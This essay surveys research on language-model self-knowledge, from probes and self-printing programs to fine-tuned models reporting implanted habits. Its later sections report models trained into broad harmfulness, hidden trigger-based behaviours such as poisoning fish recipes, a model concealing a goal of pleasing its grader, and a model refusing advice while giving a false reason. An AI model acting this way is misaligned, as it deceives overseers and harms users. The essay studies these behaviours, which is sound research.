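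Developers use self-reports to assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances. The model rated its sentiment very consistently across interviews. Its most frequent concern was whether its self-reports are valid, and it often noted that it might answer positively only because it was trained to. The card's contents list includes a test for bias toward the model's own work, but no test of whether the model can predict its behavior. Consistency is a poor substitute for such a test, because the self-predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study were also highly consistent when repeated but mostly wrong about which conditions were worse.

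### Knowing whether an answer is right

A model may still know something about itself that no outsider can work out, such as whether it has a particular fact stored in its weights. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic examined this by having models propose answers and then estimate the probability that these were correct. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, meaning that about 80% of the answers they considered 80% likely were correct.

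A model can be well calibrated without privileged access to itself. Some questions are hard for everyone, so a model that can tell hard questions from easy ones can roughly estimate its chance of answering correctly, and another model could make the same estimate.

To find out whether models have more information about themselves than this, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) examined their activations instead of their outputs. The study used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. Each probe had to predict whether a certain model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, would answer a question correctly. One probe read Llama's own activations on the question. Others read the activations of Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B on the same question, but were also trained to predict Llama's success.

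Across all the questions, probes on other models generally did about as well as probes on the model itself. This is weak evidence against privileged access, because Ashuach and colleagues found that any two of the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of the questions. If Qwen's activations indicate whether Qwen knows an answer, they will usually also indicate whether Llama does. As with exam accuracy in Blandfort and Pawar's study, this overlap left little room for probes on the model itself to do better.

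So Ashuach and colleagues rescored the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations then gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. On mathematical problems they still gave no advantage, and on a set of grade-school problems the outside probes mostly did better. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect, whereas whether a model knows a fact depends on what that model retained from its training.

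The advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues measure success by the chance that a probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Using the model's own activations typically added between 0.015 and 0.035. In one of the clearest cases, Gemma on a set of trivia questions, the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, judging from the figures. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, which the researchers take as consistent with a model gradually retrieving a memory.

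Choosing only the questions on which models disagree does not rig the test, even though it can make a probe on Qwen's activations worse at predicting what Llama knows. On these questions, Llama does not know the answer when Qwen does, so a probe trained on all the questions will wrongly predict that Llama knows it too. But this error can arise only if Qwen's activations contain information about Qwen's own knowledge in particular, which is what the experiment was looking for.

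A probe reads activations directly, so the experiment didn't require any model to report its own knowledge. A model's activations could weakly encode whether it has a fact stored, while its stated confidence depends on how hard the question seems.

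## Whether a complete self-description is impossible

A program can contain everything needed to reconstruct its own text and still have room for other work. The size argument fails for this kind of description because it assumes that a fully detailed model of an agent must be as big as the whole agent. The argument suggests that no system can hold a full description of itself, which would make some of the models' failures to predict themselves unavoidable.

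### A program that prints itself

Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. Here is one in Python:

```python
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The 41-character program stores a string as `s`, then prints `s % s`, which uses the string as a template and inserts a copy of the string into it. The copy replaces `%r`, which also puts quotation marks around it, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. Python therefore prints `s = `, then the string in quotation marks, then `; print(s % s)`, which together are the whole program.

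It might seem that the string would have to contain itself, because it describes the program and the program includes the string. But the string describes only the rest of the program and leaves a gap for its own text, which the program already has and can copy into place. The program uses the string twice, as instructions and as material to copy. (The description is complete only for a machine that can run Python.)

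A program that has its own text can do other things with it:

```python
s = 's = %r; t = s %% s; print(len(t))'; t = s % s; print(len(t))
```

This program assembles its own text, counts the characters and prints 65, its length. It does this without reading the text from a file, and the number 65 appears nowhere in the program. A longer program could search its own text for errors or run a copy of itself.

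### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this works in any general-purpose programming language. Give every program a number, and write φₑ for the function that program number *e* computes. Let *f* be any computable rule that turns program numbers into program numbers and always finishes. Then there is a program *e* for which

φₑ = φ_f(e)

In words, however you choose to alter programs, some program behaves exactly like its altered version.

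To get a quine, let *f*(*n*) be the number of a program that ignores its input and prints *n*. Kleene's theorem provides a program *e* that behaves like program *f*(*e*), so it prints its own number. If program *f*(*n*) instead computes something else from *n*, the theorem provides a program that does the same computation on its own number, from which it can recover its text.

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, gives a short proof, which in outline runs:

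1. For any number *m*, take this procedure: run program *m* on the input *m*, apply *f* to the result, and run the program with the resulting number.
2. Let *s*(*m*) be the number of a program that follows this procedure. Finding *s*(*m*) only requires writing the procedure down, so some program *t* can do it.
3. Let *e* = *s*(*t*), which is what program *t* produces when it runs on its own number.
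4. Program *e* follows the procedure for *t*. It runs *t* on *t*, gets *e*, applies *f* and runs program *f*(*e*). So *e* behaves like *f*(*e*).

In step 3, the number *t* is both the program and its input, much as the quine uses its string twice. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, concludes that any deterministic system capable of universal computation (running any program) can contain a complete theory of itself.

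### Von Neumann's blueprint

John von Neumann had found the same solution for machines in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design, which has three working parts and a tape that holds a blueprint of all three. Part A uses loose components from its surroundings to build whatever a blueprint describes. Part B copies a blueprint without interpreting it. Part C controls the other two.

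To reproduce the machine, C has B make two copies of the blueprint. A uses one copy to build a new A, B and C. C then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it, so the new machine can reproduce in the same way.

The blueprint doesn't describe the tape it is on, and doesn't need to, because B copies the tape whatever it contains. So the blueprint is enough to rebuild the whole machine, even though it is only one part of it.

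None of this lets a machine contain a copy of its entire running state. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) point out in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, though it can contain an algorithm good enough to simulate it. While the 65-character program runs, the computer's memory holds the program, the assembled text, the count so far and a marker for the current instruction. A smaller region of that memory can't keep an exact record of everything the whole memory might hold, just as 6 bits can't record every possible state of 10 bits.

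If a program takes no input, anyone can work out its state at any step by running it. An agent in a world does take input, so to work out its current state from its program, it would also need a record of everything it had taken in. Emmy could therefore know exactly how her mind works without having a complete record of what is in it. The size argument applies to her changing state but not to her program.

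### Running out of time

An agent that knows its own program might try to find out what it will do by running a copy. Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, considers a machine that has *T* steps to decide whether it will halt within *T* steps. Simulating *T* steps one by one takes at least *T* steps, and reporting the verdict takes at least one more, so this method needs at least *T* + 1 steps, which is more than the machine has.

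Sung's argument that no shortcut exists is informal. It relies on the machine being arbitrary, so that nothing about its structure can help. Particular machines often allow shortcuts. For example, if a program counts to a million and then prints "no", you can predict its output without doing the counting.

A diagonal argument, in which a program is applied to itself and the answer reversed, also works against predictors that take shortcuts instead of running a program in full. Suppose a predictor could read any program that finishes within a million steps and correctly predict, in at most 999,000 steps, whether it will print "yes" or "no". A program could then assemble its own text, run the predictor on it and print the opposite of the prediction. If the extra work takes under 1,000 steps, this program finishes within a million steps, so the predictor should be right about it. But the prediction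 is always wrong for this program, so no such predictor exists.

A predictor that is right about every program with a certain time limit must therefore sometimes take almost the full limit, or longer. A machine may still be able to predict many of its own actions quickly, but no machine can have a fast method that works for every machine like itself.

Calude and colleagues find a similar limit. A universal computer cannot always reach a program's result faster than the program does, because it would then have to reach some results faster than its own fastest program for them. Every universal predictor is therefore too slow to predict some of its own actions.

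A program can simulate part of its own run. Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to a rule that simulates a program for up to *T* steps, and get a program that simulates itself for up to *T* steps. They note that the mathematician Nigel Cutland called this program "introspection", using the word in a much more technical sense than Binder and colleagues or Lindsey do.

### Observers inside the system they observe

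In physics, Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. His result covers classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance.

Mayburov (2007) explains in *Restrictions on Information Transfer in Quantum Measurements* that an observer can't tell two states of the whole system apart if both leave the observer in the same state. Every nontrivial system has at least one such pair. In classical physics, such pairs exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

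Suppose an observer with 10 bits of memory is in a box with a lamp. The observer has 1,024 possible states and the box has 2,048, since the lamp can be on or off in each of the observer's states. The observer can use one bit to record whether the lamp is on. But it can't tell from its memory whether the record is right, because the same record can exist with the lamp on or off.

The theorem assumes that the observer's knowledge is part of its own state, and that the observer must distinguish *all* present states of the whole. It doesn't rule out an observer learning many facts about itself, or finding out later what state it used to be in.

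Breuer's theorem is about an observer measuring a larger system that contains it. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proves that an observer can't perfectly observe even its own state. The proof assumes that the observer gives a definite yes or no, that it can swap the two answers, and that a perfect observation must be right for every state the observed system could be in. To perfectly detect whether a system is in a state that would make it answer "no" when observing itself, an observer would have to answer "yes" about itself exactly when it answers "no", which is a contradiction.

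Svozil's physical argument depends on measurement disturbing what it measures. If every self-measurement changes the outcome it is supposed to report, no self-measurement can be right. Classical physics allows the disturbance to be arbitrarily small in principle, but quantum mechanics sets a minimum. This matters little to a computer reading its own program, since computers routinely read stored bits without changing them.

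### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert gave the most general version of these results in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). The paper treats observing, predicting and remembering as the same kind of activity, in which someone sets up a device to answer a yes-or-no question and the device reaches a conclusion. The device is part of the universe, so the universe's history *u* determines both the device's setup *X*(*u*) and its conclusion *Y*(*u*), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

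Let Γ(*u*) be some quantity, such as tomorrow's weather. The device "weakly infers" Γ if for every possible value γ there is a setup *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

*Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ

If tomorrow can only be wet or dry, the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be wet?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be dry?"

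Wolpert proves several limits:

- For every device, there is some yes-or-no quantity that it does not infer.
- No device infers its own conclusion. It would need a setup for the question "Is your conclusion no?", and in that setup *Y* would have to equal −*Y*.
- Two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Otherwise, one could set up the first so that *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ and the second so that *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible.
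- No two devices can "strongly infer" each other, which would require each to infer what the other concludes for any setup of the other. This limit doesn't need the setups to be independent.

These proofs don't assume limited memory, speed or computing power, and they don't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. They would apply to a device more powerful than any computer, and even to one whose input already includes the correct answer. They also hold when the prediction comes after the event. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future. The proofs of the basic results in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) extend the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

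The proofs assume a demanding standard of success. The device must give a definite answer, and it must be able to guarantee the right answer to every question about the quantity. In self-inference there are only two questions, and the trouble comes from "Is your conclusion no?", to which either answer is wrong, while either answer to "Is your conclusion yes?" is correct. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is a device that infers it, so the theorems rule out a device that is infallible about everything, but not one that is usually right about whether it would write "Fuji".

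### Receiving a description and finding one

The quine has its description because a programmer put it there. Calude and colleagues, following von Neumann, call a description "passive" if something outside the system provides it and "active" if the system finds it by inspecting itself. A finite system can use a passive description to simulate itself, but in general it can't get an active one.

One of their two reasons is that a test can destroy the evidence another test needs. For example, a machine might have three possible states and two buttons. The red button lights a lamp if the machine is in state 1, the blue button lights it if the machine is in state 2, and pressing either button resets the machine to state 1. Someone who presses red and sees no light knows that the machine was in state 2 or 3, but can no longer find out which.

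A program also can't determine its own rule by observing its outputs, because many rules fit the same observations. After 2, 4, 6 and 8, the next number could be 10, but infinitely many programs print those four numbers and then something else. Svozil notes that no general procedure can infer the rule. So although Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program contains its own description, it doesn't give an existing program a way to discover its own.

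Language models trained to predict themselves from records of their answers have much the same difficulty as the outsiders trained on those records. The undecidability result applies to methods that must succeed for every possible system, so it doesn't rule out good guesses about a particular model, but it means that a long record of behavior is not a complete description.

### Whether a shorter description would do

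One reply to the size argument is that a description can capture a system's behavior exactly without copying its parts. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, but a program of a line or two can give the same answers. A calculator that looks up its answers in the table could also store the program. It would then contain an exact description of its own behavior that is much smaller than the calculator itself.

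The reply is right that being part of something doesn't make an exact model of it impossible, but it doesn't show that a short description exists in any given case. There are about a million strings of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits, so the 20-bit strings can describe at most one in a million of the 40-bit ones. Likewise, most tables filled with arbitrary answers have no short equivalent. A trained network's weights aren't arbitrary, so they may be quite compressible, but that doesn't establish how short an exact description of the network's behavior could be.

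Even if an agent had such a description, it might be unable to confirm that the description was correct. Yanofsky uses Kleene's theorem to prove Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether a program has a particular behavior. If such a method existed, a program could apply it to its own text and then behave in the opposite way. So no general method can check whether a short program and a long one always agree, although it may be possible to prove this in particular cases.

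### Seventy billion weights

A language model's weights take up far more bits than its context window can hold. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, usually stored at 16 bits each. Its context window holds 128,000 tokens, and each token carries at most about 17 bits because it comes from a vocabulary of roughly 128,000.

| | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion × 16 | about 1.1 trillion |
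| Context window | 128,000 × 17 | about 2.2 million |

The model's weights would fill its context window more than 500,000 times. A description that filled the window would be that many times shorter than the weights and would leave no room for a question.

But every forward pass uses the weights, so the model can find out how it would complete the sentence about the mountain without having a description of them. Similarly, a pianist who has forgotten how a phrase ends may find the ending by playing the bars before it and letting her fingers continue, even if she can't describe what her memory contains. The self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suggest would work this way, so the size argument doesn't rule it out.

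The model lacks von Neumann's part B, which copies the instructions. A quine uses its string both as instructions and as material to copy, but a forward pass uses the weights only as instructions. Each layer combines the activations with its weights and passes on the result, and no step copies the weights into the activations, so the model cannot recite the weights that determine its behavior.

Someone could provide the missing part from outside. If a model can use a computer that stores its weights and can run them, it can ask a copy of itself a question and read the answer without loading any weights into its context window. At temperature 0 the prediction would nearly always be right. Anyone else with the same weights could predict the answer equally well, so the model would have a complete description of itself but no privileged access.

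The time limit does matter within a single forward pass, because a model that needs all its layers to compute "Fuji" has none left for finding its second letter.

### Telling a model to defy its prediction

A user can try to turn a language model into the contrary program by telling it to predict whether its final answer will be "yes" or "no" and then give the opposite answer. The written prediction stays in the context window, so the model can use it when generating the answer. If the model follows the instruction, its prediction will always be wrong, however much information it has about itself.

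Now suppose the tester gives the same instruction in one conversation and asks in another what the final answer in the first will be. In the first conversation, the model predicts "yes" and then answers "no". In the second, it can correctly predict "no", because the first conversation never receives this prediction and the instruction to be contrary applies only to the prediction made there.

The order therefore defeats a prediction only if the behavior can depend on that prediction. A model might also ignore the order, and then its written prediction could be right. Stating a probability instead of a definite answer doesn't help if the model is told to say "yes" whenever the stated probability of "yes" is one half or less, and "no" otherwise. Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by randomizing at the threshold, which this rule doesn't allow.

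According to notes that Calude and colleagues quote, Kurt Gödel thought that a complete theory of a person's behavior could exist, but that no "mischievous person" would ever learn it, since he could then act against it. Gödel saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want. Likewise, if a model isn't trying to be contrary, knowing what it will do gives it no reason to do something else.

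### The July 2026 argument about "quasi-introspection"

Zhang and colleagues argued in July 2026 that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". They start from von Neumann's idea that only machines above a critical size can build others at least as complex as themselves. They propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI systems, above which a system could form and use an adequate description of whatever part of itself it is improving.

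Their formal model extends the program that simulates itself for *T* steps. After the simulation, one component evaluates the result and another modifies the program's text. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program of this kind exists if both components always finish. They then set out four things that such a system can do:

- build a model of its own computation
- run that model on hypothetical inputs to predict its own behavior
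- compare the predictions with what actually happens
- modify itself to reduce the differences

They judge that language models have some of these abilities in partial form, but that the evidence doesn't show complete introspection as they define it. They suggest the models may be held back by incomplete access to themselves, one-way processing through their layers, and limited computational depth.

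Zhang and colleagues note that Kleene's theorem shows that self-simulating programs exist, but neither shows that a language model is one nor rules it out. They call their conclusion about current models an architectural assessment and their claim about the threshold a conjecture. They also accept that a self-description needn't copy every weight, so the figure of 1.1 trillion bits doesn't settle whether a complete self-description is possible.

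Their standard is also much higher than the one in the experiments. A model could predict its answers to short prompts perfectly and still not meet that standard because it couldn't modify itself. Whether a model meets the standard also depends on what counts as the system. Zhang and colleagues require a bare language model to be able to recover an adequate description of its own weights and of the mechanisms that run them. A model with access to its weights file, the software that runs it and the means to edit both would have much of what the bare model lacks, but it would still have to work out which edits would be improvements.

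## Whether models know the dispositions they learned in training

A language model could know how training changed it without knowing anything about its individual weights. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on thousands of choices between a small guaranteed payment and a 50% chance of a larger one, where the gamble is always the right answer. No example calls the gamble risky or describes the model. If someone asks the model about its attitude to risk in a new conversation, and it answers that it likes taking risks, it has described a habit it learned only through practice. Betley and colleagues reported results of this kind in January 2025 and called the ability "behavioral self-awareness". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

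Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves by showing them correct predictions. The gambling model was trained only on choices, so its description of its habit must come from something other than examples of correct descriptions. Self-simulation is little help with most dispositions. An unvarying habit is a partial exception, because the model could imagine one gamble, find that it would take it, and generalize. A more detailed habit is a harder test of whether a model knows its own dispositions.

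### One vector for the habit and its description

Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weights alone and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The smallest kind changes a layer's output like this:

output = *Wx* + α(*a* · *x*)*b*

Here *x* is the layer's input, *W* its original weights, and α a fixed scaling factor. Training adjusts only the vectors *a* and *b*. Since *a* · *x* is a single number, the adapter can only shift the output along one direction, *b*, by an amount that depends on the input.

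Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a somewhat larger adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B to make the model consistently either take risks or avoid them. They then examined what the adapter added to the layer's output on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along the same line, so the fine-tuning had in effect taught the model to add one constant vector whatever the input. For the cautious model, the tokens most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and words for "reduction" in several languages, as well as the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

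Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already had a representation of risk and that fine-tuning strengthened it. Under this hypothesis, the same representation leads the model to take gambles and to output "risk" when asked about itself, so the model doesn't need to use information about its own past choices. Similarly, someone in a gloomy mood may turn down invitations and call herself gloomy without inferring her mood from the refusals.

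Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested how well models can report habits they learned in training. They used three habits from Betley and colleagues' work: taking financial risks, writing insecure code, and trying to get the other player in a conversation game to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first or revealing that aim. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" or "What word do you want the user to say?" The table shows how often the answers matched the habit.

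| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One vector taken from the smallest adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| One vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The smallest adapter did about as well as the large one except in the word game, and a single vector reproduced most of the adapter's effect. The perfect scores for risk are weaker evidence that a habit can carry over into the model's description of itself, because one of the questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", hardly differs from the choices the model had trained on. The code results are better evidence, because "Do you write secure or insecure code?" is further from the task of writing code.

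Bozoukov and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model separately on risk and on insecure code, to see whether the two shared some general self-awareness. The vectors were nearly unrelated. With a vector from the other domain, only 10% to 22% of answers matched the habit, and removing the insecure-code direction from the risk vectors barely changed their effect. The researchers suggest that models may be adopting a separate "self-aware persona" for each context rather than developing one sense of themselves. The finding also fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, since strengthening the concept of risk shouldn't teach a model anything about its code.

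### Reporting random preferences

It is harder to see how one concept could explain accurate reports of many arbitrary numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character picks the option with the higher score:

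score = ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + … + ω₅*o*₅

where ω is the weight of an attribute and *o* is how much of it the option has. With just two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −60 for size. A condo with 0.9 for light and 0.5 for size scores 72 − 30 = 42. One with 0.5 for light and 0.1 for size scores 40 − 6 = 34, so he takes the first.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the attribute weights behind those choices. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights it was using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well, though not perfectly. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing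 each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Without the fine-tuning, the same models could not guess these weights. Their answers correlated with the weights at 0.10 and −0.01, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to dislike natural light as to like it. The fine-tuned models could not have inferred the weights from their own choices either, because those choices were never in the same context window as the question.

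Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report better by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with preferences that nobody had implanted, such as when the models chose cereal for Jean Valjean based on what they already believed about him. For these preferences, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result on record for people describing their own decisions is about 0.80.

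These results rule out guessing, but not all of the less interesting explanations. Plunkett and colleagues concede that fine-tuning a model to use certain weights may, as a side effect, have disposed it to report them without any introspection. Singh and colleagues think the controls against guessing from the question are strong, but note that the reports may come from stored knowledge about oneself rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. The model might have stored "Macbeth hates natural light" as a fact during training, much as it stored the capital of France.

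One practical difference is that stored facts can go out of date. A man who has told people for years that he drinks coffee may keep saying so for a while after he switches to tea. A useful test is therefore to change a model's habit twice and check whether its description of the habit changes each time.

### Training a model into harmfulness and back

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, did this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. They trained some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code, which partly reversed the misalignment.

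At each stage they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Harmful answers.** The models responded to 320 provocative prompts, ten times each, and another copy of GPT-4.1 graded the responses. Only the worst of the ten counted.
- **Intentions.** The models chose between a benign and a harmful option in hypothetical situations, for instance whether to reduce harm as much as possible or accept it if it served their goals.
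- **Self-assessment.** The models rated themselves on traits such as harmless or harmful and good or evil, in four ways. They picked one of two words, marked a point on an agreement scale, or gave a number. They also answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, where each language stood for one of the traits.

The original models scored 0.07 for harmful answers, showed no harmful intentions at all, and rated themselves close to 0 on every bad trait. The averages for the fine-tuned models were:

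| Fine-tuning data | Measure | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia | Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmful answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code | Self-assessment | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models described themselves as more harmful when their behavior worsened and less harmful when it later improved. Across all 15 model versions, self-assessment correlated with harmful answers at 0.79, which led Vaugrante and colleagues to propose asking models about themselves as an additional safety check during and after fine-tuning.

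The self-assessments improved more than the behavior did, though. Corrective training brought the trivia models' harmful answers less than halfway back to the original level, while their self-assessments went most of the way back. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because the measure of harmful answers counts only the worst of ten. But Vaugrante and colleagues found the same gap in the smaller models, which kept giving harmful answers after they had stopped describing themselves as harmful. The smallest code model gave slightly more harmful answers after the corrective training than before it (0.23 against 0.21). The largest trivia model recovered best, going from 0.80 to 0.18. Anyone relying on self-reports to decide when the smaller models were safe again would have stopped the corrective training too early.

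It is also unclear whether the harmful models were reporting on themselves. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that a model trained on bad examples may simply learn to describe itself as bad. If emergent misalignment amounts to playing a villain, as some researchers think, a model may call itself evil as part of the role. The answer would then be another symptom of the harmful behavior. It could still help developers detect that behavior, though a model trying to deceive them would presumably not call itself evil.

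### Habits that models do not report

Most implanted habits are harder to get a model to describe. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes from which a program had removed garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The share of dishes in which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked it to list ingredients that it would avoid and a traditional chef would use, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, fewer than the 0.48 it had named by chance before fine-tuning. Adding training examples in which a model correctly listed all five did not help.

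When asked which ingredients it would use in a given dish, the same model was right 87.8% of the time about whether it would leave out each of the five, compared with 77.4% for always guessing from how often it avoided that ingredient. It could have done this by simulating itself, in effect starting to write the recipe. So the model could apparently predict what it would do in a particular case without being able to state the rule, which is the reverse of what the experiments on risk found.

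Part of the explanation may be that listing garlic as something to avoid requires writing "garlic", and training had made the model less likely to write the word in any context. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in each dish, the fine-tuned model named at least one of the forbidden ingredients for 36% of dishes, down from 93% before fine-tuning. A version trained with rewards for avoiding the ingredients named at least one for only 14%. Training had changed what the model said about cooking in general, not just about itself. If Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is right, a model in which the concept of risk has been strengthened might similarly describe other people as reckless.

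Fine-tuned models also do poorly at describing a wider range of habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted hundreds of habits in copies of the same model, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling, or always choosing the cheapest house. When asked, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their habits less than 10% of the time, and the largest did no better than the smallest. The researchers then trained a single adapter across many of these copies to make each one describe its own habit. With the adapter, the largest model (14 billion weights) correctly described 77.3% of the habits the adapter was not trained on, and the smallest described 37.7%.

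Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge that the models already have, because a change as small as adding one constant vector to a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They don't claim that this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. The adapter is also prone to false alarms, often describing habits from its own training set that the model doesn't have. In another test, a model had learned 52 habits, all serving a hidden goal of getting high scores from the model that grades its answers. It acknowledged 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but never acknowledged the goal.

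A habit that appears only under a rare condition is harder for a model to report. Wang and colleagues' model learned almost perfectly to take risks only when a trigger was in the prompt, but could not report that it had a trigger. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on seven hidden habits, including adding poisonous ingredients only to fish recipes. The rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the habit, and where the adapter failed, the model nearly always reported something else. They argue that, without help, a model asked a general question about itself falls back on the standard assistant's answer that it is helpful and harmless. They got better results by training a separate adapter for each model on the data from which the model had learned the habit. An auditor could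 read that data instead, but these adapters sometimes revealed broad harmfulness that the data did not make obvious.

### Stated preferences and what models do

Models also have preferences that nobody implanted on purpose. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, examined whether these predict behavior, in a study at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked five frontier models which of two possible recipients of donations they preferred, for all 2,556 pairs that can be made from 72 recipients, and turned the answers into a ranking for each model. Asking a model to rank half of the recipients directly gave nearly the same order (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). Then, in separate conversations, the models did other things that involved the same recipients:

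- When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models recommended the ones they preferred, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.
- The models refused to give such advice more often when it concerned recipients they liked less (0.57 to 0.83).
- On yes-or-no questions about a text, where each correct answer would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred and one did slightly worse. The differences were under 1 percentage point.
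- On longer tasks that required using tools, preferences made no detectable difference, though the researchers could test only ten recipients per model and might have missed a small effect.

Each question had its own conversation, so a model's earlier answers could not influence its later ones. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so the strongest correlations mostly show that models answer consistently. Stated preferences were much weaker predictors of how well a model would work. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh preferences when the task is to help a user.

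The reasons the models gave for refusing were not always informative. When the money from a yes-or-no question would go to a recipient it disliked, one model tended to object that answering would be cheating. If cheating had been its real objection, the model should have raised it for every recipient. Here the model's preferences predicted its refusals better than its explanations did.

### Nobody tested an outsider

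None of the four main studies, by Bozoukov, Plunkett, Vaugrante, Slama and their colleagues, had another model predict the behavior of the model reporting on itself. Vaugrante and colleagues compared each model only with earlier and later versions of itself. Plunkett and colleagues used untrained models to show that the weights couldn't be guessed from common sense. But those models had seen none of the choices, so the test doesn't show what an outsider who had seen the choices could infer.

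GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini trained on the same 5,000 choices and learned almost the same weights, so an easy partial test would have been to check whether GPT-4o-mini's reports fit GPT-4o's weights about as well as GPT-4o's own reports did. They probably would have, in which case the models had learned something about Macbeth that any model with the same training would know. For the preferences that nobody implanted, another model might have predicted the weights from its own ideas about Jean Valjean.

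Blandfort and Pawar raise this objection to studies of stated preferences in general, including the one by Slama and colleagues. If all five models favor the same well-known charities, one model's ranking will predict another's advice, so a correlation of 0.98 is little evidence about whether a model knows its own preferences. In Blandfort and Pawar's own study, which controlled for this, direct self-reports barely predicted behavior.

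A simple control for the harmful models would be to ask them to rate another AI system as well. If a model calls every assistant evil, its rating of itself is little evidence that it knows its own dispositions.

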